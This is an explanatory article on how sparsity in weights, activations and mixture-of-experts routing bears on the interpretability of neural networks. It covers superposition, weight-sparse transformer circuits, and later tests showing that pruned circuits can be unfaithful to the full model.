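# Sparsity and the interpretability of neural networks

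## What it means to read a neural network, and three kinds of sparsity

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute and why. A network is interpretable to the extent that a person, or a tool whose output a person can check, can correctly explain its computation. Most large networks are hard to interpret. Engineers choose how a network learns, but training sets its billions of parameters without producing a description of what each one does.

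Sparsity means that most of something is zero. In a sparse network, most of the weights are zero, or few neurons are active at a time, or only a few blocks of the network run on each input. In a dense model, nearly all the weights are nonzero and all of them are used on every input. Many researchers expect sparse networks to be easier to understand, for reasons based on a theory of how dense networks store information. But sparsity also reduces the computation needed to run large networks, which makes it practical to use larger ones, and these have more parts to understand.

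### Weights, neurons, features and circuits

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all language models are transformers, whose working parts Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe in detail. Each token carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, up through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to the list. One part of a layer, the attention heads, moves information between tokens. The other part, the feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. It multiplies the list by a first grid of weights to get several thousand intermediate values, passes each value through a simple function, and multiplies the results by a second grid to get an update for the stream:

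update = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream, W₁ and W₂ are the two grids, and b₁ and b₂ are small corrections. ReLU, the simplest choice of function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The intermediate values are the neurons. A neuron's value on a token is its activation, and the neuron fires when that value is not zero. Activations change with every token, even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

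A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being inside a quotation. Some neurons stand for a single feature, and researchers call them monosemantic. Many more, at least in language models, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A feature then corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons' activations, and nobody can find it by inspecting neurons one at a time.

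Explaining a network requires knowing both its features and how it computes one from another. A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences, so that after A B C A B, the model predicts C. In a small two-layer model, two attention heads are enough to do this. The head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's list of numbers, so C's list now includes information about B. The head in the second layer uses this information to match the final B to C, and raises the probability of C as the next token.

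Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching units off by setting them to zero or freezing them at their average value. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside it is off, and necessary if the behaviour breaks when only the circuit is off. Circuits that are small, necessary and sufficient are rare, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour. Passing these tests doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the full model computes and not just its output on the test, because a part that made no difference on the test inputs may matter on others.

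When neurons are polysemantic, the usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each set of activations h as a code z over a dictionary much larger than the number of original dimensions, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises codes with many active entries, so that each input ends up as a sum of a few dictionary entries. A person or another language model then labels an entry by looking at the text on which it is most active. Many of these entries are much cleaner than neurons. The price is that the labels describe the SAE's code, which only approximates the model, and whatever the SAE fails to rebuild has no label at all. A badly tuned SAE can also waste 10 to 50 percent of its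 dictionary on entries that almost never fire.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for why training produces polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting features share them. Others had speculated about the idea, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely.

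The simplest network in "Toy Models of Superposition" receives five features, compresses them into two numbers, and has to recover all five. Each feature is either absent or takes a random value between 0 and 1. Two dimensions have room for only two features at right angles to each other. When the features are always present, the network keeps the two most important and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, the network stores four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and drops the fifth. At 90 percent, it keeps all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

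The arithmetic of a perfect pentagon shows how this can work. Call the features A to E in order around it, and let each have strength 1 when present. To read a feature off the two stored numbers, the network measures how far they point in that feature's direction. If only A is present, A reads 1, its neighbours B and E read 0.31 by accident, and C and D read −0.81. Subtract 0.31 from every reading, turn negatives into zero, and only A is left, at 0.69, which a constant rescaling brings back to 1. The false readings have gone. With two features present the same steps can go wrong:

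| Present in the input | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B, neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C, not neighbours | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and B are present together, they come out too strong. The error is worse when A and C are present together, because both disappear and B appears even though it is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error interference.

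Whether sharing pays depends on how often such collisions happen. If each of the five features is present 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 8 percent of inputs. If each is present 1 percent of the time, that falls to about one input in a thousand. Dropping a feature costs the network something every time the feature occurs, so for rare features that cost shrinks in proportion to their frequency. The cost of collisions shrinks roughly with the square of the frequency. Make the features rare enough and sharing wins. Many of the things a language model has to know are very rare indeed, such as facts about a person whom almost nobody writes about. (The toy-model literature calls this rarity "feature sparsity". It is a fact about the data, and a perfectly dense network can learn from data of this kind.)

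Sharing also makes single neurons hard to label. If the pentagon is placed on a pair of axes with A along the first, the first stored number goes up for A, B and E and down for C and D, and no single word covers that combination. Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing in a version with ten features and five ReLU neurons. Every neuron stood for one feature when features were present at least half the time. When they were present only 5 to 8 percent of the time, the network packed eight features into the five neurons, and all five were polysemantic.

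In large language models, though, superposition remains a hypothesis. It would produce polysemantic neurons, but they could have other causes. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. If this also happens in large models, ending the shortage of neurons will not by itself make neurons readable.

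### Three places to put the zeros

We can see how different the three kinds of sparsity are in a single feed-forward layer. Suppose the residual stream has 2,048 numbers per token and the layer has 8,192 neurons. Each of the layer's two weight matrices then has 2,048 × 8,192 weights, so together they have about 33.6 million. Each neuron has 4,096 connections, half incoming and half outgoing.

Weight sparsity sets most of a network's weights to exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models, the sparsest of which have only about one nonzero weight in a thousand. At that rate, a layer with 33.6 million weights keeps roughly 33,600 of them, and the average neuron keeps about four of its 4,096 connections.

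Under activation sparsity, all 33.6 million weights remain, but most neurons are zero on any one input. Gao and colleagues impose a level of one active neuron in four alongside their weight sparsity. At that level, the first grid still has to run in full, because its output determines which neurons fire. In the second grid, only the weights leading out of the 2,048 active neurons affect the result, about 4.2 million of 16.8 million. About 21 million weights therefore contribute to the result for a given token. Those in the first grid are the same every time, while the quarter used in the second changes from token to token.

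Expert sparsity means running only some blocks of a network for each token. A mixture-of-experts model, or MoE, replaces the single feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the few that run. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained a small standard MoE with 768 experts per layer, of which 38 run on each token. Each expert has 18,432 weights, so a layer stores about 14.2 million expert weights and uses about 0.7 million of them per token, plus about 0.6 million in the router. MoE models are therefore described by two sizes, total parameters (everything the model stores) and active parameters (what one token uses). The usual measure of expert sparsity is active experts divided by all experts, here 38/768 or about 5 percent, and a lower figure means a sparser model.

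A network can be sparse in one of these senses and dense in another, so a result about one kind of sparsity needs a separate argument before it applies to another. Gao and colleagues point out that an ordinary MoE is weight-dense, because almost every weight inside every expert is nonzero. All the neurons within a chosen expert may also fire. Their models, by contrast, have no experts and run every block on every token.

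### Why sparsity might help, and why it might not

The argument for sparsity is that it either prevents features from sharing neurons or removes the reason for them to share. Weight sparsity limits sharing because a neuron with four connections cannot spread a concept over hundreds of channels or serve dozens of unrelated concepts. Limiting how many neurons fire has a similar effect, since only a few can then help represent any one feature. Expert sparsity removes the reason to share. Sharing is worthwhile in a dense model because every neuron uses computation on every token, however rarely its feature appears. But if the neurons for German sit in an expert that the router can skip on French text, they use almost no computation there. Elhage and colleagues imagine the extreme case, a network that uses computation only for the neurons that fire. Such a network could split each polysemantic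 neuron into several dedicated ones without extra computation, so superposition would probably stop being the best strategy. They therefore expected MoE models to have less superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adds that a feature assigned to one expert competes for room only with that expert's other features, rather than with every feature in the network.

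The case against starts from the same saving. If idle neurons use almost no compute, builders can add many more of them, and the largest MoE models now store over a trillion parameters. Suppose researchers can explain 20 percent of a dense model with 100 million weights, leaving 80 million unexplained. Now suppose sparsity makes the parts so much clearer that they can explain half of a model with a billion weights, which takes about as much compute to run. The explained share has more than doubled, but the number of unexplained weights has grown to 500 million. For some purposes, that number matters more than the share. Elhage and colleagues wanted a list of all of a model's features because only a complete list would support the claim that the model will never do a certain thing, such as deliberately deceive its users. On this view, making the parts clearer helps little if there are far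 more of them than anyone can examine.

### What to hold equal

Testing whether a sparse model is more readable than a dense one requires choosing a dense model for comparison. The two are commonly matched by performance, active parameters or total parameters, and these criteria can give different results for the same pair of models. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) cites DeepSeek-MoE, a model with 16 billion total and 2.5 billion active parameters that performed on a par with a dense model of 7 billion parameters after training on the same amount of data. The two are tied on performance, but DeepSeek-MoE is nearly three times as efficient by active parameters and less than half as efficient by total parameters.

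Gao and colleagues compare sparse and dense models with equal loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions of the next token. Equal loss means equal ability, so the sparse model isn't easier to read just because it is less capable. Its circuits are about 16 times smaller. The comparison doesn't hold compute equal, and their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Matching compute instead would mean comparing the sparse model with a far more capable dense one.

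Equal compute per token is the natural basis for comparing MoE models with dense ones, because MoE models are designed to save compute. Mankash and colleagues adjusted a dense model to perform 133.2 million multiplications per token, against 137.8 million for their standard MoE. The MoE reached a clearly lower loss, 2.22 against 2.45, but it also stored 363.7 million parameters to the dense model's 103.5 million. Part of the apparent benefit of sparsity therefore comes from the MoE being three and a half times larger. Despite its lower loss, the standard MoE did worse than the dense model on the researchers' own readability score, which measures how well a description fits each output coordinate.

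Holding total parameters equal removes that advantage and usually puts the sparse model at a disadvantage, since it can use only some of its parameters on any input. Chaudhari and colleagues gave a dense toy network 20 dimensions and divided the same number among 4, 10 or 20 experts in MoE networks. The dense network recovered its input more accurately at every level of feature rarity. The MoE networks had less superposition, and the amount fell as the number of experts rose. The dense network's advantage in accuracy may not carry over to real language models, because an MoE that uses less compute on each token can train on more tokens with the same total compute. With total parameters and training compute both fixed, *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* reports that a carefully designed MoE can beat its dense counterpart.

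The length of training can also reverse a result. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that MoE models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million tokens, the amount a standard rule of thumb recommends for that size, but better after 4 billion.

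## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Most research on circuits tries to untangle a dense network after training. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent the tangle by training language models in which each neuron has too few connections to spread a concept widely. They then checked whether the circuits were smaller and easier to follow. OpenAI released the work in November 2025, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

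The models are small and were trained only on Python code. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, generated the training data, about 35 billion tokens, of which 10 billion are deliberately simple and repetitive. The researchers hoped that simple data would make tidy circuits visible in small models, but they did not measure how much of the tidiness comes from the data.

### Training on a shrinking budget of weights

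The architecture is close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and most of the training procedure is standard. At each step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and the optimizer changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. After each step, Gao and colleagues also set all entries in each weight matrix to zero except those with the largest absolute values. They keep the same fraction of entries in every matrix.

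A weight that falls to zero can become nonzero again. The optimizer keeps computing updates for all the weights, including those at zero, so a missing connection returns if a single update makes its weight larger than the smallest weight kept. The set of connections can therefore keep changing during training.

The budget of nonzero weights starts at the full number and shrinks steadily over the first half of training (the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models). As it shrinks, the researchers raise the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, in proportion to 1/√L₀, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights. Without this adjustment, shrinking the budget gradually brought no benefit. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The limit on nonzero weights also covers the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token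 when it enters the network.

The procedure has two exceptions. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, to reduce the chance that it stops firing altogether. This rule raised the loss and had no clear effect on readability, and the researchers are unsure whether they would use it again. They also add a dense table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token. The table lowered the loss, and a person can read it directly. It also means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens commonly follow which.

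The models make their activations sparse in a similar way, keeping only the largest quarter at each point in a layer. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between ability and readability, but too much made it worse. Sparser weights by themselves also concentrated more of the residual stream's activity in a few large values.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

To compare the readability of models numerically, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the type of quote that opened it. In another, a variable named `current` is initialized as either a set or a string, and the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the detail that decides the answer.

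For each task, they then looked for the smallest part of the model that can do it. They divided the model finely, into nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one residual channel (one position in a token's list of numbers) at the point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

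The search attaches an adjustable number to every node. If the number is positive, the node stays. Otherwise its activation is frozen at its average over the whole training text. An optimizer adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. An on-off switch gives the optimizer no slope to follow, so the method borrows the slope of a smooth curve in its place. Finally, the researchers adjust the number of nodes until the task loss reaches a target, normally 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They count the edges that remain and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks (the twentieth root of the product), so that one very large circuit does not dominate the result.

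Using the average as the "off" value affects which parts of a circuit are found. A common alternative, activation patching, replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt of the pair, so it misses anything the two prompts share. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts of a pair use the same variable name, so patching would overlook the part of the circuit that copies the name into the answer. Freezing nodes at a general average reveals such parts and gives larger but more complete circuits.

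On this measure, circuits in sparse models were 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models of equal pretraining loss, and the gap was similar across a wide range of target losses. In the reverse test, the researchers disabled only the few nodes of a circuit and left the rest of the sparse model intact, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are therefore both sufficient and necessary for these tasks, as far as the tests can detect.

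That sense is weaker than faithfulness. Pruned models often give badly calibrated probabilities, so the method rescales and shifts the final scores, and Gao and colleagues write that they are unsure whether this is principled. Their circuits also fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires that the result stay the same when any node outside the circuit is set to any value it takes on ordinary text, not only its average, and that two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) later found that this kind of pruning can produce small, readable circuits that misdescribe the model.

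### How one model closes a string

Even a small circuit may not make sense to a person, so Gao and colleagues also worked through three circuits for simple-looking tasks by hand, spending about a day on each. The string-closing circuit is the smallest of the three, and we can follow it from beginning to end.

It depends on an attention head, so it helps to see first how a head moves information. For each token, the head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. To update the last token, it compares that token's query q with the key kₜ of every token t so far, and uses the results to average the values vₜ:

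weight on token t = exp(q·kₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ)

output = Σₜ (weight on token t) · vₜ

The keys thus determine where information comes from, and the values determine what arrives.

Suppose the model has read `print("Circuit sparsity` and has to close the string. In its vocabulary, a bracket and an opening quote form one token, either `("` or `('`. Each of the two tokens has its own residual channel, 207 for the double quote and 205 for the single quote. The first feed-forward layer has one neuron for each type, number 863 for double quotes and number 2790 for single quotes. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 becomes positive for either type, marking an opening quote, while channel 460 becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

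In layer 10, attention head 82 uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. Its query at the last token is a constant positive number. The key is large only at the opening quote, so nearly all the weight goes there. With made-up numbers, if q·k is 6 at the quote and 0 at nine other tokens, the quote receives 98 percent of the weight. The head therefore copies the quote's type, positive or negative, into channel 83 of the last token, which raises the probability of the matching closing quote. The whole circuit has nine edges:

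| Connection | Edges | Information carried |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 207 to neuron 863 | 1 | The token is `("` |
| Channel 205 to neuron 2790 | 1 | The token is `('` |
| Both neurons to channel 985 | 2 | A quote opened here |
| Both neurons to channel 460 | 2 | Which type it was |
| Channel 985 to the key of head 82 | 1 | Where to copy from |
| Channel 460 to the value of head 82 | 1 | What to copy |
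| Value of head 82 to channel 83 | 1 | The type, now at the last token |

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a less technical account of the work, counts five residual channels here, while the paper counts 12 nodes. The figures agree because the paper counts channels 460 and 985 twice, once where the feed-forward layer writes to them and once where the attention head reads them. The other eight nodes are channels 205, 207 and 83, the two neurons, and the head's query, key and value.

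The researchers tested whether the query can be treated as a constant, the one part of this description that sounds too simple. Replacing the real query with a constant on all text, not only on this task, raised the model's average loss by 0.000026 per token. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. A constant therefore captures most of what the query contributes.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no part in closing strings. Gao and colleagues think there are few enough edges that somebody could have found the circuit by following them, without knowing the task in advance. Some of the circuit's nodes also keep their meaning outside the task. On ordinary code, the head's output to channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers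 picked this example because it was so clean, and they report that other nodes are less clean.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined the same question one weight at a time. They switched off a weight, collected the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They scored each rule, with 1 being perfect, on text the language model had not seen. A rule about double-quoted strings scored 0.99 for the weight from channel 207 to neuron 863, but the best rule for another weight into the same neuron scored zero.

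In a sample of the model's nonzero weights, about 15 percent had a reliable rule. The rate was 9.6 percent in a sparse model trained on simple stories and 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same architecture and data. Since the dense model was analyzed the same way, this is good evidence that weight sparsity makes single weights more meaningful. But a rule of this kind predicts only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Most nonzero weights have no reliable rule, though some of them may be interpretable in terms the method cannot express, because its rules look only at nearby tokens.

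### Counting brackets, and a failure the circuit predicted

The other two circuits are in OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, a released model with about 0.4 billion parameters, including the zeros. The first determines whether a list should end with `]` or, for a list inside another list, `]]`.

The circuit works in three stages. First, each `[` token activates a few residual channels that mark open brackets. Next, a head in layer 2 combines these marks into a value. Its queries are almost zero, so every token gets the same weight and the head averages the value over all the text so far. It writes the average to channel 1249, which measures nesting depth. Finally, a head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no signal. This head has an attention sink, an extra constant in the denominator of the weights that is large enough to keep every token's weight near zero unless the query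 is strong. The depth in channel 1249 supplies the query, and only a nested list makes it strong enough. When it is, the head writes to channel 1079, which raises the probability of `]]`.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count open brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average, 0.1, as one among 10. From this Gao and colleagues predicted two ways to make the model fail. A stray `[` in a comment before a flat list should raise the average, and the full model did then close the list with `]]`. Making a nested list very long should dilute the average. As the list grew towards 70 elements, the activation in channel 1249 fell, and so did the model's probability of the correct `]]`, until the model output `]` instead.

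These failures are stronger evidence for the circuit than the pruning results, because the researchers predicted them from the circuit's mechanism and then observed them in the unpruned model, on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may estimate depth by a similar average, although other mechanisms could cause the same failure.

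The three-stage account is a simplification. The channels in it have 283 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the string circuit. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two activations to compensate. They argue that the omitted parts are redundant. For example, layer 3 seems mainly to amplify the depth signal from layer 2. The average loss per token rose by 0.0007 when they replaced layer 3's contribution with a multiple of layer 2's signal, and by 0.004 when they removed it. They warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide superposition.

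The other circuit tracks whether `current` is a set or a string, and is only partly explained. When the variable first appears, a head in layer 4 copies its name into the token that follows the equals sign, either `set()` or `""`. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it. The channels involved have 100 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace either this circuit or the bracket counter without examples of the task.

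### Ability against clarity

The 16-fold figure comes from one pair of models. Gao and colleagues trained a range of sparse models, with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, to see how readability changes with size. They plotted each model's pretraining loss against the average size of its circuits.

With the total number of weights fixed, a smaller budget of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but a higher loss, so the budget sets a trade-off between interpretability and capability. Making the model wider while keeping the same budget improved both. If the width doubles, the network has twice as many neurons, each with twice as many possible connections, but the same number of nonzero weights. The average neuron then has half as many nonzero connections, so it can serve fewer purposes. The network also has more ways to place its connections, so training can choose a better arrangement.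 Specifying which L₀ of the N weights are nonzero takes roughly L₀ · log N bits, so a larger N lets the same budget encode somewhat more.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to build large readable models, because larger models need not have messier circuits. However, the improvement comes from adding weights that are almost all zero, and current training methods still use computation on them.

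Longer training lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger. The researchers also measured clarity by whether each node in a circuit can work with only two values, on and off. If it can, an explanation only has to cover when the node is on. Widening the model with the same budget improved this measure too. At a fixed total size, more nonzero weights also improved it, even though they made circuits larger. This is probably because a model with few connections has to pack more information into the strength of each signal. The bracket counter does something similar when it uses one channel for several depths. Greater sparsity therefore makes circuits clearer by reducing the number of connections, but it may not make what each connection carries easier to interpret.

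### The cost, and what remains tangled

Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense models, both to train and to run. This is partly because GPUs multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones, and partly because the training method leaves many neurons dead. The researchers expect to reduce the extra compute but not eliminate it, and they rule out training a frontier model this way.

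The researchers also could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas an ordinary language model has billions. Even in the small models, circuits for harder tasks spread a concept across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be the best strategy for a network, in which case more sparsity will not eliminate it. Alternatively, their models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while the dictionaries of large sparse autoencoders have millions of entries.

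Closing a string is also much simpler than the behaviour that people worry about. When Gao and colleagues announced the work on the Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty in the paper. Even if all goes well, circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be enormous at this level of detail, and people would probably need automated tools to understand them. Capable models might also do some things in ways that have no simple description.

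### Bridges to existing dense models

Sparse models might help to explain dense ones even if they cannot replace them. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at this by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with translators between the two that they call bridges. Each attention block and feed-forward layer has a bridge before it, made up of an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse. A bridge is much like a sparse autoencoder, except that its code is the sparse model's activations, so the computation from one code to the next is also sparse.

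Training minimises four things together:

next-token loss + translation error + difference(dense → sparse) + difference(sparse → dense)

The first term is the sparse model's ordinary loss. The second measures how badly the bridges translate in each direction. The last two come from hybrid runs, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge at a single point and finishes in the other. They measure how much the hybrid's prediction differs from the dense model's. If the sparse model predicted the same tokens through an unrelated computation, its intermediate activations would be of little use to the dense model, and these two terms would be large.

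The researchers tested the result by steering, which means deliberately changing an activation and observing the output. They used a four-layer dense model and four-layer sparse partners. In the sparse model for the quote task, they picked a channel that distinguishes single from double quotes. They gave the models a double-quoted string, calculated how the channel would differ for a single-quoted one, and sent that difference across the bridge into the dense model. As they strengthened this change, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply.

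The other test used the fact that a colon follows `while True` and a new line follows `return True`. One sparse channel tracks whether the current line began with a word such as `while` or `if`. The researchers gave the models a line with `return True` and steered the channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues conclude that this at least partly edited the dense model's own representation.

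Both results show that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that influences the dense model. They don't show that the dense model computes that direction through the same circuit, and they cover two tasks with channels that the researchers chose by hand. The tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict are largely the same ones that are hard for dense models, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting weights. This gives modest support to the idea that the two kinds of model work alike.

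### Two ways round the cost

Gao and colleagues propose two ways to learn about frontier models without making them sparse. One is to build a series of readable models, up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and catalogue the circuits they use. If the same patterns recur in dense models, researchers would know what to look for in larger ones. They say their main goal is a fully explained model of roughly that level, but it would have far more than the tens of millions of nonzero weights at which their method begins to struggle.

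Researchers could also try to explain only part of what a frontier model does, by training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would leave most of the frontier model unexplained, but it could support an argument that the model is safe in one respect. OpenAI also hopes to find more efficient ways to train readable models and ways to extract sparse circuits directly from dense models.

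Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, attempted this kind of extraction without training a sparse model at all. They take a weight matrix W from a finished dense model and approximate it as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs, produces one number and writes it to a few outputs. Researchers can switch these units off one at a time, as they would with neurons. Fitting A and B requires sample activations, but less than 1 percent of the data that rival methods use to train their replacements for the same matrix. When the replacements were equally close to the original model, the circuits of Yan and colleagues usually needed fewer connections to reach the same sufficiency and necessity.

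Researchers have applied the method to much larger models than weight-sparse training has reached, including Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. In that model, however, they replaced only one matrix and left everything else dense. The largest whole-model replacement covered the 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small. The small errors in each matrix add up, so the researchers had to train the nonzero values further. The product AB only approximates W, so a circuit found in it may differ from what the original matrix does. Gao and colleagues' sparse models do not have this problem because they run on the sparse weights themselves.

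## Outside tests of the small circuits

Even in a weight-sparse model, a circuit is only the part that remains after pruning. The search that Gao and colleagues use finds the fewest nodes that get a task right, but it does not reward nodes for functioning as they do in the full model. A small, readable circuit could therefore correctly explain the pruned model but not the full one. Jacob Drori, a researcher in a fellowship program run by the AI company Anthropic, tested for this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

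### A replication on simple stories

Drori trained four small models, each with two layers, on two billion tokens of simple English stories. One was dense. In the other three, one weight in 64, 200 or 500 was nonzero. Three tasks took the place of the 20 Python ones:

| Task | Example prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | when leo ran to the beach, | he |
| Two names | when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him |
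| Question mark | why do you want that key | ? |

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. These results support Gao and colleagues' finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, on a different kind of text. They are weak evidence about whether the gap is 16-fold, because Drori counted nodes while Gao and colleagues counted edges, and the four models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights.

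The circuits also looked readable. In the task with two names, one head attends mostly to the early part of the prompt, where the first of the two names appears, and passes on whether that name is male or female.

Drori changed one detail that matters later. Gao and colleagues freeze a deleted node at its average activation, while Drori set it to zero, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. (A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.)

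### Circuits that the full model does not use

Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," the right answer was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Computing this would not help a model predict the stories it was trained on. Yet about 30 nodes were enough to bring the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to about a 95 percent probability for the right answer. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

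The search can do this because it has so many circuits to choose from. A model with 10,000 nodes contains more than 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30, and some of them are likely to turn the difference between male and female names into a preference between almost any two words. Drori points to earlier work in which similar masking made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. The real task needs only a third as many nodes, which is mildly reassuring, but finding a circuit of a few dozen nodes is not enough to show that the model uses it.

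A pruned circuit can also solve a real task by a different method from the full model's. In the full model, one attention head in the second layer attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning kept this head for the pronoun task but removed all its query and key nodes. Every q·k is then zero, so the head gives each of the n tokens the same weight, 1/n, and averages their values. The average works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Anyone who read only the pruned circuit would wrongly conclude that the full model never uses attention to single out the name.

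Pruning can also change a node's meaning, because the node's activation depends on earlier nodes and pruning switches most of those off. In one circuit for the question-mark task, a node is negative on questions and near zero on other sentences. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question. Similarly, a node in a two-name circuit tracks the gender of the first name only after pruning. The change seems milder in Drori's remaining example, where a node that is positive on male names in the full model becomes negative on female names in the pruned one. The node is higher for male names in both models, so pruning may only have shifted its activation by a constant.

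The most convincing evidence comes from prompts unlike those used for pruning. Drori pruned the two-name task using only prompts in which the names have opposite genders. Two rules then fit equally well, and they separate only when both names have the same gender:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
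| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her |

The full model in this test got 89 percent of the opposite-gender prompts right and 81 percent of the same-gender ones. Drori pruned it 100 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they contained only the second rule. The full model cannot be relying mainly on that rule, because a circuit with only that rule predicts the opposite of what the model usually does on same-gender prompts. The model may still use the rule a little, which would fit its lower score on those prompts.

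### How normalization strengthens a weak signal

Part of the trouble may come from normalization. At several points, including just before the final prediction, a transformer rescales each token's list of numbers h to a standard size. In the simplest version,

normalized h = h / √(average of h²)

Pruning removes most of what the nodes write into the residual stream, so the stream gets smaller and the final normalization divides by a smaller number. Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 1 to the direction that favors "he", and the whole stream has size 100. The normalized signal is 20/100, or 0.2. If pruning keeps only four of these nodes and the size of the stream falls to 10, the normalized signal doubles to 4/10, or 0.4.

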